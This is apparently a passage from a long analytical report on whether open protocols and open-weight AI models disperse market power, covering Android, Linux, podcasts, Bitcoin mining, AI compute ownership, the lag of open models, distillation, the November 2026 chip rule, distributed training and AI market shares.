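The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes the contracts. To get the Play Store, a phone maker had to install Google Search and Chrome. It also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. A maker that tried a fork on one model would have risked losing the Play Store on all its others. Some makers and mobile operators also received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they agreed not to install a competing search service on a range of devices.

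The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began its investigation in April 2015. In 2018 it decided that Google had abused a dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. In 2022 a lower court rejected the finding about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal.

The judges accepted that people tend to stay with whatever is already on their phone, and that Google hadn't shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained its success. They also held that the Commission didn't need to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The judgment is therefore good evidence that the contracts protected Google, but not of how much. After 2018 Google let European phone makers sell phones running Android forks and began to charge for its apps instead, yet it still handles more than 90%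 of mobile searches in Europe. Either the contracts mattered less than the Commission thought, or the change came too late.

Huawei's experience helps separate the effect of Android's open code from that of Google's services. In May 2019 American trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, though Huawei could still use the free Android code. In the second quarter of 2020 its shipments outside China fell by 27% from a year earlier, while those inside China, where phones don't have Google's services anyway, rose by 8%. The pandemic distorted sales that spring, but it can't easily explain such a large gap. In China, several phone makers and Tencent run their own app stores on the same free code. Open code helped to disperse power there, but only because Google's store wasn't available.

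Android is probably the best counterexample so far to the strong claim that openness prevents concentration. Google's contracts imposed unwelcome rules on phone makers for years, although anyone could legally copy the code. Phone makers' freedom to fork it didn't stop the contracts, which lasted until a regulator stepped in. This weakens the objection that Android wasn't a fair test because the contracts were illegal.

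### Linux

Linux is the free operating system at the core of Android and of most servers. A new version of its central program, the kernel, appears every nine or ten weeks, and around 2,000 developers contribute to each one. Companies pay most of these developers. The company that contributes the most, often Intel, usually accounts for only about a tenth of the changes.

These companies compete elsewhere, but each needs Linux to work with its own products. A firm that kept its improvements private would have to adapt them to every new version by itself, which is expensive. The licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to share the code. Companies therefore have two reasons to work on a common version, though the licence can't be the whole explanation, because some projects without such a rule also attract many companies.

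Linux development is still centralised. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, has the final say over what goes into the official kernel. In October 2024 his colleagues removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of people who maintain parts of it, because of sanctions. Those developers could keep the code and develop their own version, but few users would have switched to it.

Users have had more success against companies that sell Linux. In 2020 Red Hat, which IBM owns, announced that it would end CentOS, a free copy of its main product that many firms relied on. Within months, outsiders released two replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux. Users could switch to either with little trouble, so exit and forking worked much as the optimists expect.

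The profits from Linux are less dispersed than the work of developing it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 60% of the market for renting out computing power, and much of what they rent out runs Linux and other free software. Linux's licence requires people to share their changes only if they distribute copies, so a cloud company can run a modified version on its own machines and sell access to it without sharing anything.

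Small companies that wrote free database software hoped to earn money by running it for customers, but they faced a serious problem when Amazon could offer the same program on its own cloud. MongoDB changed its licence in 2018 to prevent this, as did Elastic in 2021 and Redis in 2024. The new licences did not meet the standard definition of open source, and neither do the licences of some open-weight AI models.

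Amazon responded to Elastic's licence change by forking the last free version. When Redis changed its licence, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a fork called Valkey within about a week. Elastic and Redis have since offered their code under an open-source licence again. The threat of a fork disciplined these small suppliers, as Hirschman's account of exit would suggest, but it did so on behalf of much larger companies, which had the engineers to maintain a fork and the data centres to profit from it.

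### Podcasts

A podcast is a set of audio files and an RSS feed, a small file at a fixed web address that lists the episodes. Any app can read the feed, so the maker of a show doesn't need a deal with each app. If the maker switches hosting companies, the old address can redirect apps to the new one, and subscribers usually don't notice.

Size brings few advantages in podcasting. Hosting a small show costs a few dollars a month, and a listener loses nothing if their friends use a different app. Apple has run the most important directory of shows since 2005, but it doesn't host the audio and lets other apps search the directory.

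Spotify tried to change this by spending more than a billion dollars, starting in 2019, on podcast companies and exclusive shows, including *The Joe Rogan Experience*, which it took off other apps in 2020. By 2024 Spotify had given up exclusivity for Rogan's show and most others. Advertisers pay for listeners, and a show on one app reaches fewer of them.

YouTube may be a greater threat to open podcasting. By 2024, about a third of weekly podcast listeners in the United States used it more than any other service. YouTube stores the videos itself and recommends what to watch next, and podcasters can't redirect their YouTube subscribers to another host. RSS still works as well as before, but it can't help a show find listeners, and that help may be the input that's becoming scarce.

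### What standards can do

Nottingham concludes from cases like these that the engineers who write standards can't force a company to connect its service to others, because standards are voluntary. Refusing to standardise a protocol because someone might centralise it wouldn't help either, since companies have built centralised services on almost every internet protocol.

Some functions even need a centre. Two people can't both own example.org, so DNS needs a single agreed list of names. In such cases Nottingham looks to governance by bodies such as ICANN, a non-profit that oversees the list with representatives of users, companies and governments. Bluesky plans a similar approach for its account directory. Nottingham warns that such bodies suit only narrow tasks and that the companies they oversee may capture them.

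He thinks standards can do more to help people switch suppliers. They should be complete enough that one supplier can replace another without proprietary additions, but simple enough that a company doesn't have to be very large to implement them. Standards can also limit what intermediaries see. Network operators used to be able to read and alter most web pages. Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) largely ended this without changing who owned the networks.

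Companies may refuse to adopt standards that make it easy for customers to leave. Nottingham replies that they can still earn money from other parts of the product, citing Christensen's argument that profits move to a neighbouring stage. That may well persuade companies to cooperate, but he also concedes the sceptics' main point about where the profits go.

A law can require a company to connect its service to others, which an open standard can't do. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges WhatsApp to exchange messages with other services that ask. The first two to connect, in November 2025, were small apps called BirdyChat and Haiket. This obligation doesn't give people a reason to use the smaller service, so it may take years to have any visible effect.

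### The cases compared

| System | Open part | Scarce input | Measured concentration | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin pools | Protocol and software | Capital reserves | HHI of 1,620 by label, about 2,150 with AntPool's group | Switch pools within minutes |
| Email | Protocol | Spam filtering and reputation | Google and Microsoft: 38.6% of popular domains | Keep their addresses when they move, if they own the domain |
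| Web | Standards, Chromium code | Engineers, default positions | Chrome: about two-thirds of use; Google: about 90% of searches | Change browser or search engine |
| Mastodon | Protocol and software | Reliable operators, an audience | Top 5% of servers: 90.6% of users in 2018 | Move their followers, but not their posts |
| Bluesky | Protocol and most software | An audience | One company: about 98% of accounts, leaving out the bots on one host | Move everything, if they prepare |
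| Android | Code | Play Store and Google's other services | One company controls the main app store outside China | Makers can fork, but lose Google's apps |
| Linux | Code | Data centres | Largest contributor: about a tenth of changes; three cloud firms: over 60% of their market | Fork, or switch to another version |
| Podcasts | RSS | Listeners' attention | YouTube: first choice of about a third of US listeners | Change app or host |

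These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and the figures measure different things (domains, accounts, servers and lines of work). Open systems that nobody adopted are missing. The comparison can suggest which conditions help to disperse power, but not how often they occur or how much each one matters.

Low economies of scale seem to help most in keeping power dispersed. A beginner can publish a podcast just as well as a large company can, and podcasting is the most dispersed case here. Browser engines cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to develop, and few remain.

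Easy switching seems to protect people better against sudden harm than against a slow accumulation of power. It helped CentOS users, who had lost something they needed, but has done little in search, where most people are content with the default.

Bluesky is far more concentrated than Mastodon, even though its accounts are easier to move. Mastodon's users had to choose among many servers from early on, while nearly all of Bluesky's users started on the company's own. Portability may limit what a host can do to its users even if it doesn't lead many of them to leave.

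Enforced interoperability is the hardest condition to judge, because few governments have tried it for long. Bitcoin's nodes enforce it in an unusual way. Google could close its chat service to outsiders and keep its users, but the mining pools that wanted bigger blocks in 2017 couldn't get Bitcoin's users to follow them. Mining rewards also grow only in proportion to the work done. For both reasons, mining is a more favourable case for openness than most of the others.

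## What is scarce in advanced AI, and how far does the comparison with mining hold?

AI companies and Bitcoin miners compete for resources including electricity, land with a grid connection and the output of a few advanced chip factories. AI companies also need data and researchers, which miners hardly need.

### What developers have to pay for

Chips and the power to run them are the largest expense in advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI's compute drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and training.

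Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experienced researchers are valuable because they already know which methods work and can skip many of these experiments. Meta reportedly offered a few of them more than $100 million each in 2025. But their knowledge spreads through published papers and job changes, so newcomers can get it more easily than a gigawatt of power.

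Much of the text for early training is free on the web, but books and examples written by experts are not. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had used pirated copies of their books. Feedback from users may be even harder for a newcomer to get. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. A developer that gives away its model's weights often can't see how people use the model.

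Serving customers can use up a developer's compute even after the model is finished. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own chips. Openness can therefore help a developer with little compute reach more users, but companies with spare chips get part of the business.

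### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

Even if the five were equal in size, any four would hold 57%, so the Nakamoto coefficient is at most 4. Their shares alone give an HHI of at least 1,000. By contrast, it took 55 to 60 miners to make up half of Bitcoin's capacity at the end of 2020. Epoch's data don't cover every chip, but the five would still own half of all AI compute even if Epoch had missed compute equal to 42% of what it counted.

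Most of the companies that train leading models rent their compute. Epoch measures compute by comparing it with the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
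| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Amodei's claim that the frontier labs have the most compute is therefore only partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic use a lot of compute but own very little of it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Like mining pools, they decide what other people's machines work on. But miners can leave a pool within minutes, while AI companies usually rent data centres for years. Anthropic also rents from Google and SpaceX, which both sell competing models.

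For now, the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, which leaves some for newcomers to rent. Epoch AI thinks the labs' share could grow much larger within a few years. After that, the labs could expand only about as fast as manufacturers produce chips. The largest data centre owners were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

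Nvidia also depends on these companies. Between 2024 and 2026, its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data centre revenue, which supports Artzi's point that it would benefit from having more of them.

### From mining to AI hosting

Miners spent years securing sites with large grid connections, and AI companies now want those sites. In the third quarter of 2026, TeraWulf, an American miner, got 83% of its $76 million in revenue from leasing space for AI and other heavy computing. Its revenue from digital assets, mainly bitcoin, fell 69.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026).

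Riot Platforms signed a $28 billion lease, the largest in its history, for its site in Corsicana, Texas (Moadel, *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease*, 2026). Riot sold 20,264 bitcoin in the first nine months of 2026 and planned to spend most of the $1.5 billion it raised on data centres (NewsBTC, *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B*, 2026). In December 2025, Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease worth about $7 billion for a site in Louisiana that Anthropic would use.

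Core Scientific's results give a rough idea of why miners are switching. In the third quarter it earned $215.4 million from hosting other companies' computers and billed for 485 megawatts of capacity, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). If customers had used all that capacity around the clock, the company would have earned about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the late November mining rate, a machine of average efficiency for 2024 earns less than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and one that needs half as much power earns less than 8 cents.

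The comparison makes AI hosting look better than it is, because AI buildings cost far more than mining sheds and hosting revenue may include payments for electricity, which the host passes on at cost. But a miner also has to buy its own machines, while a hosting customer supplies its own chips. An AI company can afford to pay much more for a powered site than most miners can earn from it.

IREN went further and bought AI chips to rent out. *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (NewsBTC, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from AI computing rose from $71 million to $200 million in one quarter, while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million.

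When miners move into hosting, they spread ownership of AI sites a little, because they are separate companies and mostly much smaller than Google or Amazon. This does less to spread control of AI, because a miner that leases out a building for 15 years has little say over what the tenant does with it.

### Where the comparison holds

Mining and AI both allow free entry and reward scale, but the differences between them matter for how much openness can do:

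| | Bitcoin mining | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Anyone | Anyone who can train a model or download one |
| Chip suppliers | Bitmain's machines produced 82% of the hashrate in the 2024 survey | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
| Largest owners of machines | Three biggest listed miners: about 19% | Five companies: 71% |
| Main advantage of size | Cheaper power and machines | The cost of training one model, spread over all its customers |
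| If a rival doubles its equipment | Everyone else's share of the reward falls | A downloaded model works as well as before |
| If the business fails | Only other miners want the machines | Many other businesses can use the chips |

A miner earns less whenever rivals add machines. But if a clinic saves 200 hours a month by using an open model to write up patients' notes, it still saves that time when a hospital buys a better model. The clinic and the hospital may compete to rent chips, which can raise the clinic's costs, but the clinic can avoid this if a small model on its own computer is good enough.

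In direct contests, though, the mining formula applies to AI almost unchanged. Suppose a bank and a gang of hackers search the same software for flaws. If the bank's search effort is *a* and the gang's is *b*, the bank finds a given flaw first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), just as a miner with hashrate *h* on a network with total hashrate *H* wins *h*/*H* of the blocks. A better free model that doubles both *a* and *b* doesn't change the odds. If both use the same model but the bank has ten times as much compute, the bank finds the flaw first about 91% of the time.

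Much of military competition works this way. A drone's software, for example, needs to be better than the enemy's. AI research may work this way too, if AI does most of the research and the lab with the best model and the most chips can use them to build the next model sooner. In these fields, open weights can remove the leader's advantage in models but not in compute.

Success in cyber conflict depends only partly on having the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open model GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker without the best model could do the same by acting before users receive the update.

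Ordinary business falls in between. A translation agency with an older model can translate as many pages as before, but may lose customers to a rival with a better one. Unlike bitcoin miners' customers, the agencies' customers gain from the race because they get better translations.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a contest favours closed labs depends partly on how far open models lag behind. Three recent estimates use different methods.

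*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap over the first five months of 2026, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

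| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Published September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Timing explains part of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. By Raschka's method, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a figure from just after a major release makes open models look closer than an average over several months does.

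The choice of tests also matters. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Raschka instead used an index designed for comparisons over time, because the tests in the Artificial Analysis index change from one version to the next.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public tests or train on leaked answers, but the private tests may also measure different skills.

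How far open models lag depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on expert-graded professional work. Under the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

In cyber security, Epoch found a gap of 6 to 7 months in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 4 to 7 months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in this field when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The gap therefore seems to be larger in one of the fields where relative capability matters most.

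All the estimates leave out models that companies haven't released. Edwards and Emberson note that their figure probably understates the gap when closed labs hold back their strongest models, for instance for safety or commercial reasons.

The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla's data suggest that the length of task closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lead of 4.4 months they can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If the length doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same lead would let them manage tasks about three times as long.

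Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this projection is weak evidence that the gap will close, because Mozilla calls its calculation simplified and Epoch's general estimate of the gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

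But the lag is much smaller than it was a few years ago. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, compared models on the tests in use when they were current, with the best result on each test set to 100. Meta's open Llama 2 averaged 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

### How distillation narrows the gap

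Open models stay close partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer writes many questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model, and discards answers that fail a check. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word, as in ordinary training.

Training a model on examples written by a stronger model is cheaper than paying experts to write them or letting a weak model find good solutions by trial and error. The developer also avoids some of the experiments that the stronger model's maker had to run, but still needs compute to train its model and serve customers.

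Distillation also makes open models partly dependent on closed ones. Someone has to pay to train the stronger model, and its owner can refuse customers who seem to be copying it. A student model can surpass its teacher after further training, but a developer that relies mainly on distillation will tend to stay behind the leaders.

American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had missed its schedule for GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed safeguards against distillation.

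Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If so, the restrictions may be pushing developers to find more efficient designs that everyone can use once the weights are public.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

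*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. At 400 trillion operations per second each, these would need more than seven months to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between several buildings.

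Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except qualifying buyers with American headquarters. That exemption favours the American companies that already own most AI compute.

The Business Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, but the forecast is useful for estimating the effect on the gap.

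Suppose each new Moonshot model is *L* days behind when its weights come out, and the next one follows *T* days later. Between releases, the lag grows from *L* to *L* + *T* days, averaging *L* + *T*/2. If *L* stays at 64 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the average lag is about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with one every year. This roughly agrees with *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

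The effect on open models could be smaller than the calculation suggests, because other developers will release models in the meantime. If Chinese progress stopped, Amazon's Ergo would soon be the best alternative, and on 3 December it was less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the lag could also grow more than calculated, because a developer with less compute may release weaker models as well as fewer.

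The rule may also make compute cheaper for others. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% from $7.72 an hour at the end of October. This is modest evidence, since rental prices change for many reasons.

### Training across many small sites

If a few companies own most of the large data centres, people with smaller computers could in principle pool their machines, as miners do, but this is much harder for AI training. Miners can guess independently, while chips training the same model have to keep synchronising its weights.

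In ordinary training, the chips share their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, these changes total 144 gigabytes. Sending them over a 500-megabit internet connection takes 38 minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Much faster links inside a data centre keep the delay short.

Developers of distributed training reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for a while before sharing a compressed summary of its changes. The American start-up Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that it finished in November 2024. Its sites exchanged changes only once every 100 steps. At its peak, the run used 112 H100s in 14 servers on three continents.

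Covenant-72B, which a team on the Bittensor network trained by early 2026, is probably the largest well-documented run so far in which anyone with suitable equipment could take part. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives the following comparison, with Epoch's estimates for the other models:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
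|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | About one-eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 times |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 140 times |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 times |

Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Both models date from 2025, so the largest runs today may be bigger. The distributed runs grew about eightfold in 16 months, or nearly fivefold a year. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so distributed training isn't obviously catching up.

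Nous Research, another American start-up, began training a model with 40 billion weights on its Psyche network in May 2025, with a target of 20 trillion tokens. Reaching that target would take about ten times as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

"Small sites" is also a relative term. A server with eight H100s, as used for INTELLECT-1, cost several hundred thousand dollars, so these projects mostly bring in small companies and data centres with spare capacity, and few households. Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from an open model by Z.ai.

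Distributed training may work better for the later stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Scattered computers can attempt the tasks independently and send back only the text of their answers, which is far smaller than a set of weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, again starting from a Chinese open model. Developers who can start with a strong free model may not need to match the leaders' first and most expensive stage of training.

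Bittensor adds a payment system that its designers modelled on Bitcoin. It will issue at most 21 million TAO tokens and periodically halves the rate at which it issues them. Some participants do AI work, and others, called validators, score it. The scores determine who gets the new tokens, so AI developers on Bittensor split a fixed reward, as miners do.

Unlike the solution to a Bitcoin puzzle, a contribution to an AI model can't be checked with a single calculation. Bittensor therefore relies on validators' judgment and gives more weight to those with more TAO behind them. Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined 64 of its specialised subnetworks in 2025 and found considerable concentration in both TAO holdings and rewards. Rewards depended much more on how many tokens participants had than on the quality of their work. Lui and Sun worked for FLock.io, which runs a competing network, but they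 used public blockchain records that others can check.

One proposal was to limit how much of a large holder's stake counts. But holders can get around this by creating more wallets and dividing their tokens among them. The same problem of unlimited identities led Nakamoto to tie influence to computing power.

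## What open-weight models have changed in the AI market

Few organisations can train a leading AI model, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can sell access to the model. If openness disperses power in AI, customers should pay less and have more suppliers to choose from.

### Use and revenue

Companies mostly use AI models through an API, which lets their software send text to a model, and they pay by the token. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied this market in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 suppliers of open and closed models. They recorded each model's daily token use and prices from May to September 2025 and multiplied the two to estimate revenue.

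Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and brought in about 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average that summer, while open models cost $0.23, or 87% less. Competition between hosts probably explains a good part of the difference. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. So publishing weights brought in more sellers, as the weak claim predicts.

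Most customers stayed with closed models, which is harder to explain. For each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open one that cost less and scored higher on a standard test. If customers had switched whenever such a model existed, they would have paid about 70% less. Nagle and Yue estimate that this would have saved the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025.

That estimate is probably too high. Open models lag further on private tests than on public ones, so some customers may have paid for quality that the public tests didn't measure. If everyone had switched at once, the hosts would also have needed far more chips, and their prices would have risen for a while.

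Nagle and Yue also calculated what users of open models would have paid if only closed ones had existed. The extra cost was 1% to 3.5% of the market's revenue, or $350 million to $1.2 billion a year, because cheap closed models could do much of the same work. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the weak claim, and the effect is small. But the calculation holds closed models' prices fixed, so it leaves out any discounts their suppliers gave because of competition from open models.

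OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. Its customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they were probably more interested in open models than most AI customers. On the other hand, OpenRouter can't record the use of models that companies run on their own machines.

### The 88% figure

The investment firm Menlo Ventures separately estimates that three companies have 88% of American businesses' AI use. For *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies, weighted the answers by company size and checked them against published finances. They put Anthropic's share of spending on models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had only 1%.

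Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its survey ranked first. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, has invested in OpenAI, which its survey ranked first with about 56% of spending. The rankings may differ partly because Menlo also counted start-ups, many of which use Anthropic's models for coding, while a16z surveyed chief information officers at large companies. Investors in general have large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which together received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026).

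The market was highly concentrated, whichever survey is right. The HHI was at least 2,770 based on Menlo's shares, and at least 3,100 based on OpenAI's share alone in the other survey.

### What changed in 2026

Open models have since become far more popular, at least among customers who use gateways, services that connect software to many models. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway, and its figures come from *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the next monthly report. The latest figure for OpenRouter, another gateway, comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

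| Gateway and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69% | |

Open models accounted for a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But in June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open model in production. Much of the growth came from consumer products such as personal assistants, where Vercel found that DeepSeek had taken business from Google.

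Nagle and Yue's finding that customers neglect open models therefore no longer holds for token use on these gateways, but it still holds for spending. In July, closed models received 91% of the money spent through Vercel. The July figures imply that a token from an open model cost less than a fifth as much as one from a closed model.

Open models may have dispersed power despite their low share of spending. If they were nearly free, their share would be close to zero however many people used them. A better test is whether closed suppliers can still charge high prices. Anthropic's large revenue suggests that many customers will still pay extra for a closed model, though it doesn't show how much of that revenue is profit.

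### Who makes the open models

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured who supplies open models using Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. They counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Their main results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

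Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of open-weight model downloads. Then the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion drew in thousands of hobbyists, and concentration fell steeply. It began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular. Among models published in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

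Unaffiliated individuals had a larger share than either country, at 33.8%, and international online groups had 23.8%. Many of them adapt other people's models. Some train a model further on examples of a particular task or artistic style. Others use quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two bytes cuts the memory a model takes up to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. One group that repackages models for home computers, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek's 9.6%.

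The groups that adapt open-weight models have spread some of the power to decide what a model does and who can run it, but they depend on others to train the original. The download shares understate this dependence, because a repackaged copy of Qwen counts towards the repackager's share rather than Alibaba's.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a company can download a model once and run it a million times. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so the figures are weak evidence about the market for the most capable models. Four of the researchers work for Hugging Face, but they published their data so that others can check the results.

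Newer figures suggest that the shift to China has continued. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those. No company has stayed in the lead, however. According to Tunguz, DeepSeek led at first, then lost ground to MiniMax and Moonshot, and later to Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. Customers now rely on several competing Chinese developers, which is better for them than relying on one, but all of these developers answer to the same government.

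### Did open models bring prices down?

Closed suppliers cut their prices sharply in the summer of 2026. The dates and prices in the table come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) and Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). Each pair of prices is for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
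| 13 August | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | About twice as much, for the previous version | $0.75 / $3.75 |
| 21 August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| 1 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50, for Fable 5 | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25, for Opus 5 | $4 / $20 |
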